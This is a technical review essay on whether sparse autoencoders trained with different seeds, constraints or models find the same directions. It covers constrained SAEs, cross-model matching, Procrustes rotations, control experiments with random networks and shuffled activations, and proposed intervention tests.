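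The gains on real activations were smaller. ConSDL's dictionaries had an average agreement of 0.84 across 36 combinations of model, width and sparsity, using two vision and two language models. The activation strengths of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. Agreement was 18 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 2 per cent higher than the best type. Correlation was 36 per cent higher than the average, but only 13 per cent higher than the best type on that measure. ConSDL is also slower to train, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

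Agreement can be misleadingly high if every run learns many copies of the same few directions, because each copy is then easy to match with one from another run. In one of their comparisons, SAEs trained on the image model CLIP without the penalty on similar directions had an agreement of 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Adding the penalty left only one duplicate and lowered the agreement to 0.78.

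### Ordered latents

Wang and colleagues give the latents a fixed order. During training, the SAE has to reconstruct activations from only its first few latents, with a varying cut-off, so the early latents must carry the most useful information. The loss of a linear autoencoder without sparsity determines a subspace but not its axes. With perpendicular decoder directions, the same technique makes that autoencoder select the principal components in order of variance.

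Agreement scores ignore the order of the directions, so ordering can raise them only by changing which directions the SAEs learn. On artificial data with 100 features, ordering raised agreement between seeds from 0.57 to 0.66 and the average cosine with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81, while reconstruction error fell from 0.026 to 0.007. The ordinary SAEs had therefore settled in worse solutions, which ordering helped training to avoid.

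Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order their latents only in groups, on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The early latents of the ordered SAEs agreed more, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over all 4,096 latents the ordered SAEs agreed less.

Ordering the latents can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose that half the activations are copies of one unit vector and half are copies of another, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. A latent halfway between the two leaves only 5 per cent of the squared length unexplained. If the SAE has learned the true directions and keeps only its first latent, it loses half of the activations entirely. When training uses one latent half the time and both latents otherwise, the average error is 0.25 for the true dictionary and 0.05 for the halfway latent alone.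 This contradicts Wang and colleagues' theorem that the ordered loss always recovers the true dictionary if the spark condition holds.

### Directions built from data

Fel and colleagues restrict where the directions can point. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder direction is a weighted average of activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Averaging over every activation would take too much computation, so they group similar activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction.

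On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 latents, agreement between seeds was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version, and both explained about 89 per cent of the variance. High agreement is easier to achieve without explaining that much variance. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its directions from data points, matched the 0.93 but explained only 55 per cent.

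The archetypal directions are more similar to one another than the TopK directions are, which makes matches easier to find. The most similar pair had a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, and a single axis accounted for about 17 per cent of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7 per cent.

Some of the agreement may also come from shared initialization. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode initializes each latent at the cluster centre with the same index and keeps the centres fixed during training. If two runs use the same centres, they begin with identical dictionaries. Recomputing the clusters with a new seed for every run, or starting from random weights, would show how much the shared initialization contributes.

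But other tests suggest that the restriction does more than create agreement. Fel and colleagues made images that each combined four objects and measured how accurately the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.81 for TopK.

### When the method imposes the agreement

Researchers could make SAEs agree perfectly by giving them all the same fixed list of random directions, but this agreement would provide no evidence about the network. Ordinary quality checks might not reveal the problem. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests.

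A constraint can raise agreement by keeping training out of bad local optima. The original loss should then fall, as it did with ordering on Wang and colleagues' artificial data. If the true directions are known, training should also recover them more accurately. This agreement is evidence about the data, because the data already favoured the solution that training found.

A constraint can also make SAEs agree by singling out one of many equally good dictionaries. The circle of weekdays in the previous section had many equally good sets of three latents. A rule that one latent must point at Monday would make all SAEs agree, and so would a rule that one must point at Tuesday, but the two rules would produce different directions. Such a rule would make SAEs easier to compare, but the agreement would come from the rule rather than from the network, just as maps agree by convention that longitude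 zero runs through Greenwich.

The archetypal results look more like a choice of this kind. Different TopK runs on DINOv2 matched the archetypal SAEs' reconstruction quality but disagreed with one another, so reconstruction and sparsity alone were not enough to determine one dictionary. The archetypal restriction may select a better dictionary, as the object test suggests, but the reason for preferring that dictionary must come from such tests, not from agreement between runs.

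ConSDL clearly avoids bad solutions on artificial data, but on real activations it reconstructs about as well as ordinary SAEs, so its reconstruction doesn't show that it found a better optimum there. It also divides concepts differently from ReLU and TopK SAEs. When Choi and colleagues made the dictionaries for CLIP four times as wide, the ReLU and TopK SAEs each kept almost the same latent for golden retrievers, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. ConSDL's latent had six counterparts in the wider dictionary, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. SAEs trained with one method may therefore agree with each other but find different features from SAEs trained with another.

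Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. The first is to remove the constraint after training and continue training from the constrained solutions. If the SAEs still agree, the data may determine the directions, though the SAEs could also be stuck in a shared local optimum. If they drift apart without any rise in the loss, the constraint was selecting among equally good solutions. The second is to train with a different but equally reasonable constraint, for example by building an archetypal dictionary from different points, and check whether the SAEs find the same directions.

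## Do sparse autoencoders trained on different models find the same directions?

Cosines between the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different models are meaningless without a shared coordinate system. Some researchers train the SAEs separately, run both models on the same text, and match latents that activate on the same words. This lets them compare the geometry of the matched sets. Others train a single dictionary on several models at once.

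### Latents that respond to the same text

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. They then recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer. This is the best of about 590,000 candidates, so they measured the chance level by replacing the Mamba SAE with a random one of the same size and sparsity. They also compared SAEs that had less separating them:

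| What differs between the two SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the SAE | 0.806 |
| The language model's seed as well | 0.725 |
| The language model's architecture as well | 0.681 |
| One SAE is random | below 0.20 |

Two SAEs trained on the same model already fall 0.194 short of a perfect score of 1, which is most of the total shortfall. Training the language model from a new seed adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds 0.044. A poor match between the SAE latents of two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless we know how well two SAEs trained on the same model match.

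The matched latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. The Mamba model has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and latents from Pythia's layer 5 most often matched latents near Mamba's layer 10.

A high correlation doesn't always mean that two latents are close in meaning. Wang and colleagues noticed that some pairs with lower correlations were as similar in meaning as pairs with higher ones, and they think the complexity of the feature matters. A latent for the word "in" should be easy to match in almost any model, because the text alone determines when it is active. For an abstract idea, which passages activate the latent depends much more on the model.

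### Why latents match better than neurons

The same study matched Pythia's neurons with Mamba's nearest equivalent. On average, a neuron's best match had a correlation of 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15 per cent of neurons had a match above 0.4, while over 55 per cent of SAE latents had a match above 0.7.

Superposition could produce such a gap even between networks that represent exactly the same features. Suppose two networks each represent cats, dogs and fish with only two units:

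| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | cats + fish | dogs + fish |
| Network B | cats + dogs | fish + dogs |

If the three features vary independently and by equal amounts, unit 2 has a perfect counterpart, but the two versions of unit 1 share only the cat feature and have a correlation of 0.5, so the average correlation is 0.75. Rotating B's units cannot turn them into A's, because the two networks mix the features differently. But if only one animal usually appears at a time, an SAE can recover all three features from either network, and every latent has a counterpart with a correlation close to 1.

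Networks can therefore share features even when agreement between their units is low. The earlier results on neurons are evidence that networks don't share axes, but much weaker evidence that they don't share features. The size of the gap in Wang and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret, because Mamba has no real counterpart to a transformer's neurons and the SAEs provided far more candidates to choose from.

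### The geometry of matched latents

Correlated activity shows that two latents respond to the same text, but not that their directions are arranged in the same way. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the arrangement too. They compared models that share a tokenizer, so that activations could be paired token by token:

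1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlates most with its own.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have none in common, and pairs that share a partner with another pair.
3. Put the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two matrices, with partners in the same row.
4. Compare the matrices with measures that ignore rotation.
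5. Shuffle the pairing many times and recompute the scores, to find the chance level.

One of the two measures, SVCCA, drops the dimensions in which the directions vary least and then applies canonical correlation analysis. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every two latents in one SAE and between their partners in the other, then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. For instance, if the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in one SAE, their partners should be close together in the other.

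Agreement was highest between middle layers. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 after shuffling, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. Groups of latents with related meanings also agreed across models. Between two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 after shuffling. Not every group scored clearly above its shuffled pairings. Between two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, but about 7 per cent of the shuffled pairings scored at least as high.

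The filters left only 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs, typically 20, so these results show a shared arrangement among the latents that are easiest to match. The share that remained also depended on how well the SAEs were trained. With Lan and colleagues' own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, it was only 2 to 4 per cent.

The RSA score is low, but it would be 1 if one set of directions were an exact rotated copy of the other, because rotation preserves distances. SVCCA tolerates stretching as well as rotation, so the two scores together suggest that a linear map relates the directions much better than a rotation does. But RSA is also sensitive to noise here, because most pairs of unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. Their distances are nearly equal, so small errors can scramble the ranks.

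### One dictionary for several models

Training the SAEs together removes the need to match them afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE on several vision models. At each step, the SAE encodes one randomly chosen model's activations and is trained to reconstruct every model's activations for the same images from the resulting code. Each latent has one strength but a separate decoder direction in each model.

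Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did something similar for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first cut it into stretches that end at the same place for all four. Each model m has its own encoder, which computes a vector of strengths aₘ for the shared latents. The latents that become active are

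TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖)

Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. In half of the training steps, the choice is based on one random model alone, so that the SAE also works when only one model is available. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activations, once from the model's own strengths and once from those of each other model.

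The shared SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83 per cent for SAEs trained on each model separately. The correlation between a shared latent's activations in different models was 1.8 times as high as the correlation between latents from separate SAEs that the researchers matched after training.

Some of that correlation comes from the method. *SPARC* (2025) also makes all models use the same active latents, and under this constraint its latents correlated even more strongly than SharedSAE's. When Ognev and colleagues selected the active latents separately for each model, SharedSAE's latents correlated more strongly, and SPARC's explained variance on Gemma fell from 63 to 25 per cent. Only separate selection tests whether the models respond alike, and even then the training has rewarded similar responses.

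The factor of 1.8 is also an unreliable measure of how similar the models are, because joint training would raise the correlations even if the models were no more alike. SAEs trained separately on one model disagree partly because many dictionaries reconstruct its activations about equally well, and joint training selects one dictionary for all the models. The loss in reconstruction from sharing a dictionary, three percentage points, is better evidence of similarity. If the four models had mostly different features, a shared dictionary of limited size would reconstruct their activations much worse than separate ones. The small loss suggests that at least most of the variance doesn't require features peculiar to one model.

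Adding a model after the dictionary has been trained is a harder test, because that model had no influence on the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze their dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder, which performed nearly as well as a dedicated SAE. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, and an ordinary SAE is then trained there. The SAE left 13 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained for the four models it was trained on, and 11 per cent for OLMo, which was not used in its training. This is encouraging, though OLMo's adapter may omit whatever doesn't fit the common space. For 590 candidate latents, the lists of inputs that most activated each latent in different models had a median overlap of 0.57 (inputs in both lists divided by inputs in at least one). For lists of equal length, this means about 73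 per cent of the inputs were the same.

### Carrying an SAE from one seed to another

Networks with the same architecture allow a more direct test, because an SAE trained on one will run on another without changes. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, each copy with its own seed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took the nine copies of Pythia-70m, which has 512 coordinates in its residual stream. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the other eight, at seven places in the network. He then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the activations of each pair of copies and tried again:

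| Measure (range over the seven places) | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

Always predicting the average activation gives an explained variance of 0. An SAE whose output had the right variance but was unrelated to its input would score −1, because the variance of the output would add to the error. So the SAE fails completely in most of the network without the rotation, but reconstructs activations well with it.

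*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that rotation has a similar effect for models trained separately on different languages. Matching activation vectors across two models succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases without rotation and in 88.7 per cent after a single Procrustes rotation. More flexible maps fitted the vectors more closely but retrieved fewer correct matches.

The correlations support a weaker claim than McCann's conclusion that SAE features are universal up to a rotation. Each correlation compares the same latent of the same SAE in two models, with no search for the best match, so the chance level is near zero and even 0.25 is evidence that the models share something. But if the rotation had turned one model's features into the other's, the correlations would be close to 1. Part of the shortfall could come from latents near their activation threshold, which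 a small error in the rotation can switch on or off.

Explained variance is too insensitive to reveal this shortfall. McCann ran a control on a much smaller transformer, with 104,000 parameters, trained to check whether brackets match. The SAE's explained variance was 0.98 to 0.99 on rotated activations from another seed, but it was also 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contains no features beyond its mean and covariance, so a high score mostly shows that the input varies in the right directions by the right amounts. One could check how much the Pythia scores depend on mean and covariance by aligning only the principal components of two copies, without pairing their activations, and applying the SAE again.

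McCann also suggests rotating steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. But in the Pythia experiments, he applied the vectors to other seeds without rotating them, and they changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. Unrotated vectors therefore have a different effect in another seed, but the experiments don't show whether rotated ones would work.

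### The decoder-cosine puzzle

McCann also trained an SAE on each copy of Pythia and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of the latents had a cosine above 0.5 with some latent in the other copy's SAE, and each latent's highest cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93. In McCann's interpretation, the decoders' agreement hides a failure of the encoders, which read from a rotated frame.

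This can't be right if the rotation is random. An SAE's decoder writes into the same space that its encoder reads from. Suppose a feature has direction d in the first copy, and the rotation Q maps the first copy's activations to the second's. The feature's direction in the second copy is then Qd, which is about 90 degrees from d. An SAE that learned the feature there would have a decoder direction near Qd, so its cosine with d would be near zero. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match should reach only about 0.16 by chance, so a score of 0.92 must come from something other than features the two models share.

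The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. McCann doesn't state the seeds or the number of training steps, so this is a hypothesis. If it is true, the decoders were identical before training, and the score only reflects how little they moved. If two directions start out identical and drift in unrelated ways, a cosine of 0.92 means each moved about 16 degrees.

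The small amount of data makes this plausible. McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on the same 256 sequences of 256 tokens, a total of 65,536 tokens, or about 16 per latent. Song and colleagues used 500 million tokens and reached an average cosine of only about 0.80 between SAEs trained on a single model. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations well long before their decoders agree between seeds. In that early phase, the decoders agreed no better than random dictionaries do. Liu confirmed the delay on Pythia-70M. SAEs with separate starting weights and this little training would probably disagree even on one model, let alone on two.

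Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can reconstruct well even when their directions stay close to their random starting points, so good reconstruction doesn't rule the hypothesis out. The agreement drops to 62 per cent of latents just before the final output matrix. McCann attributes this drop to differences between the copies' output matrices, but the decoders might also have moved further from their starting points at that layer.

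There is a precedent for shared starting weights producing agreement. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, returned to the archetypal SAEs described in the previous section, whose training runs all begin from the same cluster centres. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions and measured the average cosine distance between matched latents of two runs (1 minus the cosine, so lower means more agreement):

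| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, separate random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start alone produced more agreement than the archetypal restriction. When Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from separate random starts on Pythia-160m, the distance between runs after 50 million tokens was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The restriction therefore slowed convergence to a common solution in this setting. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and pictures from a single class, so the restriction could still help elsewhere.

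Three checks on McCann's SAEs would be easy to run. If the SAEs shared their starting weights, latent 700 in one should usually match latent 700 in the other. In independent SAEs, the latents would be in unrelated orders. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds should lower the raw cosines to about 0.16. If the models share features, rotating one decoder into the other's frame before comparing them should raise the cosines of well-trained, independent SAEs far above that level. Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing latents by their activity and using measures that rotation doesn't affect.

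### How random is the rotation?

The strongest claim McCann makes is that the rotation between two seeds can't be told apart from one drawn uniformly at random. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he asks readers to examine this claim most closely. Part of the evidence is the distance between the rotation R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

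‖R − I‖² = tr((R − I)ᵀ(R − I)) = tr(RᵀR) − 2 tr R + tr I = 2d − 2 tr R

because RᵀR = I and tr I = d. Each diagonal entry of R is the cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated copy. In a random rotation these cosines are as often positive as negative, and their sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the number of dimensions. For d = 512 the distance should therefore be √1024 = 32, give or take 0.03. McCann measured 31.99 on average, with most values between 31.94 and 32.03.

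McCann compared an early and a late snapshot of one Pythia run and found a distance of 16.81, which he describes as roughly half the distance between seeds. By the same formula, the trace is 371 and the average cosine between an axis and its rotated copy is 0.72, so the frame stayed largely in place during that part of training. For the small bracket model, which has 64 coordinates, McCann reports that the distances between independent seeds are within 5 per cent of 11.31, the distance predicted for random rotations. But the smallest, 10.80, implies a trace of 5.7, almost six standard deviations above the average for random rotations. This model encodes position with six quantities that are the same in every run, which might explain the excess.

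A distance of 32 also doesn't show that the two networks have unrelated axes. If the second network had exactly the same axes as the first, but numbered in a random order, one coordinate on average would keep its place. The trace would then be about 1, and the distance would be about √1022 ≈ 31.97.

McCann's eigenvalue test has the same weakness. A rotation's eigenvalues are points on a circle that describe the angles by which it turns, and those of R were spread as evenly as a random rotation's. But a random reordering of 512 coordinates also has almost evenly spread eigenvalues. Eigenvalues also don't depend on the coordinates used to write the rotation, so they can't show whether particular axes are special.

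The relevant test is the distance from R to the nearest reordering P, which would be zero if the networks shared all their axes. McCann found a distance of 29.6. By the same algebra, ‖R − P‖² = 2d − 2 tr(PᵀR), so the matched axes have an average cosine of 0.144. The largest entry in each row of a random rotation averages about 0.13, or 0.14 if an axis may also match the reverse of another. The networks' axes are therefore not just reordered, and any systematic match between them must be weak. A slight match is still possible, because the excess over chance depends on how the search treated signs, and McCann gives no figure for random matrices put through the same search.

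De Varda and colleagues also found only a slight preference for native axes in the residual streams of language models, where they matched just 0.02 better than rotated ones. Their test is better suited to detecting this preference because it compares the responses of individual axes before and after rotation. The Procrustes fit depends mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot, while the distances above count all 512 dimensions equally. Where the activations hardly vary, the data barely determine R, so it can look random whether or not the two networks are similar there.

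## Does agreement across runs show that these are the directions the network uses?

When a direction recurs across runs, something probably made it more likely than the alternatives. But we can't tell from recurrence alone what that was, because several explanations may predict the recurrence equally well.

### What a recurrence is worth

If a direction fixed by the data reappears in a second run 95 per cent of the time, and one that is free to vary reappears 20 per cent of the time, then a reappearance is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely for a direction fixed by the data. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the second run should now think there is an 83 per cent chance that the data fix the direction.

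Now add a third explanation, that the SAE's training method favours this direction whatever the network does, and suppose that it also predicts recurrence 95 per cent of the time:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of recurrence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data fix the direction | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| The method favours the direction | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| The direction is free | 33% | 20% | 10% |

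The recurrence is evidence against a free direction, but it doesn't favour the data over the method as the explanation. More seeds wouldn't change that. Ten independent recurrences would favour the data over a free direction by almost 6 million to 1 (4.75¹⁰), but the odds between the data and the method would still be even.

We could test whether a direction comes from the method or the data by training the SAE on activations that lack the structure in question. If the direction would still appear 95 per cent of the time under the method explanation, but only 5 per cent of the time under the data explanation, then its absence would be 19 times as likely under the data explanation.

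*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) presents a taxonomy built from an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on a layer of the reasoning model ORZ-7B. The researchers retrained the SAE five times, and on average 93.3 per cent of latents matched between runs at a cosine of 0.7. They concluded from this that the taxonomy comes mainly from the geometry of the activations, not from the seed. Chance can't explain so many matches in a space with thousands of dimensions. But a method with its own rule for choosing axes could give equally consistent results, and even if the geometry fixes the directions, the model might not compute with them.

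### Principal components recur too

PCA is the clearest example of such a method. Return to the crop network, whose hidden units represent rainfall and sunshine and whose output is 2 × rainfall + sunshine. Suppose that each varies by the same amount from day to day, with a variance of 1, and that rainy days tend to be less sunny, with a correlation of −0.5. The covariance matrix is

Σ = [ 1, −0.5 ; −0.5, 1 ]

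and the variance along an axis u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. This is largest, at 1.5, along (1, −1)/√2, which is rainfall minus sunshine. It is smallest, at 0.5, along (1, 1)/√2, which is rainfall plus sunshine. PCA therefore returns these two axes. If the data follow a bell curve, two separate samples of 1,000 days should give axes only about 2 degrees apart.

The network's output changes only along (2, 1), which is 72 degrees from the first principal component and 18 degrees from the second, so the output depends on both components. The components come from ordering directions by variance. Changing the output weights from (2, 1) to (1, 3), for a crop that needs more sun, would therefore change how the network uses its hidden vector but not the principal components.

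An SAE's loss also depends only on the activations it reconstructs, so two networks with identical activations at one layer and different weights after it would give identical SAEs. Agreement between SAEs is therefore direct evidence about the activations but only indirect evidence about how later layers use them. It is indirect evidence because training shapes a layer's activations to suit the layers that follow, but the activations also contain structure from the input that later layers may ignore.

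*activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws the same distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. In the comments, one of its authors adds that a model needn't use a structure just because its activations contain it, but agrees that the argument isn't decisive. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain recordings. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that methods such as PCA optimise particular statistical properties, which needn't match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

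Peng and colleagues found that many SAE directions recur across different collections of text, but few principal components do. PCA chooses directions by variance, which depends heavily on which texts are in the sample, so its components change from sample to sample. The SAE directions must depend on something more stable. But all the texts went through the same embedding model, and neither method took into account how that model's vectors are later used.

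### Controls for the rival explanations

Each possible source of agreement calls for its own control:

| Possible source | Control | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights or layers | Retrain the networks and SAEs from separate random starts | Agreement falls |
| Data statistics | Use different data, or artificial activations with the same mean and covariance | Agreement falls on different data, or survives on artificial activations |
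| Architecture | Compare untrained networks, or networks with different architectures | Agreement survives without training, or falls between architectures |
| Optimiser | Train networks with Adam and with SGD to the same loss | Agreement falls between optimisers |
| SAE method | Use another method, or apply the same one to shuffled activations | Agreement falls between methods, or survives shuffling |

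Few of these controls isolate a single source of agreement. Using an untrained network, for example, removes the effect of training but keeps the architecture, the text and the SAE method the same. If the agreement remains, training the network wasn't necessary for it, but any of the other three could be responsible.

### Random networks and shuffled activations

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used random networks to check the usual measures of SAE quality. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled latent and used it to judge whether highlighted words had activated that latent.

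In many settings, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was narrow in the largest models and wider in the smallest. For comparison, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector for every word, including repeats. The descriptions then scored little better than guessing.

One explanation they suggest is that text is already sparse. Any particular word is rare, and a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a direction for it. The latents from random networks did tend to respond to one word-piece or a few, and this range did not widen in later layers as it did in trained networks. The descriptions may therefore have been accurate, but about properties of the text that were present without any training.

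These tests measured descriptions and reconstruction, not agreement between seeds. According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the automated description method partly explained them. Gerasimov and colleagues later compared agreement and found far fewer stable latents in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one, even though descriptions of the random network's latents could still score highly. In that experiment, agreement was a better sign than description scores that training had created the structure.

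A different control gave the opposite result. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They trained SAEs on its 128-dimensional activations, on those of an untrained copy, and on activations shuffled by rearranging each coordinate's values separately across particles. The shuffling preserved each coordinate's distribution but removed the relationships between coordinates.

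Halfway through the network's particle-processing layers, 6.0 per cent of latents had a match in another seed at an absolute cosine above 0.9. For the shuffled activations the figure was 21.9 per cent, and with one choice of SAE settings at a later layer it reached 74 per cent. Agreement was higher after shuffling even though shuffling destroys everything the network computed by combining coordinates. This is probably because shuffling makes the coordinates independent. If each coordinate is often close to zero and occasionally large, the shuffled data form a cross with arms along the coordinate axes, like the example in the section on sparsity, and every SAE can find those arms.

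The random-network control tests whether agreement requires training, and the shuffled-activation control tests whether it requires any relationship between coordinates. An SAE could pass the first test by finding trained structure in single coordinates and still fail the second.

Good performance doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder at its random starting values. In the third, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on the quality of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on making targeted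 edits to a model, compared with 0.72.

Agreement between SAEs of the third kind would depend mostly on where they started. If two of them started from unrelated directions, and one latent in each moved as far as possible towards the same feature, each latent would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. The two latents would then have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. If they had started from the same direction and drifted in unrelated ways, that cosine would be at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The benchmark scores could be equally good in both cases.

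However, random directions do worse than learned ones on at least one task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same number of features and almost the same number active on average. The random version did worse at matching symbols, so what the SAE had learned mattered for that task. The comparison was imperfect because 11 per cent of the random features were never active on the sample used to set their threshold.

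### Directions that matter but don't recur

Two networks can solve the same task in different ways, and each can depend on its own axes. Consider the task of answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A counts the inputs:

A(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

Network B compares them:

B(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

| x, y | Units of A | Units of B | Output of either |
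|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

No unit in A resembles a unit in B. Across the four inputs, A's first unit has a correlation of 0 with both of B's units, and A's second has a correlation of −0.33 with both.

Yet both networks depend on their axes. If we rotate B's values by 45 degrees before the ReLU, its units give (0, 0) for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which require different outputs. If we do the same to A, the first unit becomes constant and the second takes the values 0, 0.71 and 2.12 as the count goes from 0 to 2. No weighted sum of these plus a constant can give the required outputs of 0, 1 and 0. Retraining the output weights therefore wouldn't fix either network. But a researcher who compared the two networks would find no agreement and might wrongly conclude that their axes were arbitrary.

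Directions can also fail to recur between SAEs trained on the same network. Neeraj and Sarkar removed each latent's contribution from the later layer of their particle network and measured the change in the output. Of 12,211 latents, 917 had a larger effect than most of the random directions and shuffled latents used for comparison. Of those, 259 also tracked a known property of jets, but only 37 of the 259 had a match in another SAE.

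Latents that affect the output and have a recognisable meaning are about three times as likely to recur as latents in general (14.3 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent), but most of them don't. Training the SAEs on five times as many jets hardly changed this. None of the 37 latents would count as an established feature on its own, because none passed all the tests once the researchers corrected for having tried thousands of latents. An effect on the output also doesn't show that the network treats a latent as a unit, since a mixture of several useful directions would have an effect too.

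Recurrence may also depend on the other latents in the dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six simple statistics to predict which latents will recur, and a classifier fitted to one model also works on larger models and on another model family. If crowding by similar latents makes a latent less stable, the same direction could recur across small SAEs but not across large ones trained on the same network.

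### Testing axes inside a shared subspace

A direct test would have to combine agreement with intervention. It could run as follows:

1. Train several networks from separate random starts. In each, use distributed alignment search to find a subspace of k dimensions whose contents, when swapped between inputs, change the output as predicted. Check the result on new inputs.
2. Run the networks on the same inputs, record the activity inside each subspace, and fit a rotation R that brings one network's activity as close as possible to another's.
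3. Fit axes inside each subspace separately, for example with a small SAE, without using the other networks.
4. Carry the first network's axes across with R, match them to the second network's axes, and average the absolute cosines. Repeat this many times with an extra random rotation inside the subspace to find the chance level.
5. Swap one axis at a time and check whether matched axes have the same separate effects in both networks, and whether randomly chosen axes in the subspace lack them.

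The random rotations matter because, as shown earlier, even unrelated axes match well in small subspaces.

The last step is necessary because principal components could pass the fourth. Suppose a subspace represents a city's location, and the proposed axes are latitude and longitude. If we replace Oslo's longitude with Tokyo's, the network should put Oslo in Tokyo's time zone but still place it north of Paris. Swapping along an axis halfway between the two should disturb both answers. If every choice of axes worked equally well, the network would be using the subspace but no particular axes in it. This would happen if the later layers only computed a single weighted sum, as in the crop network.

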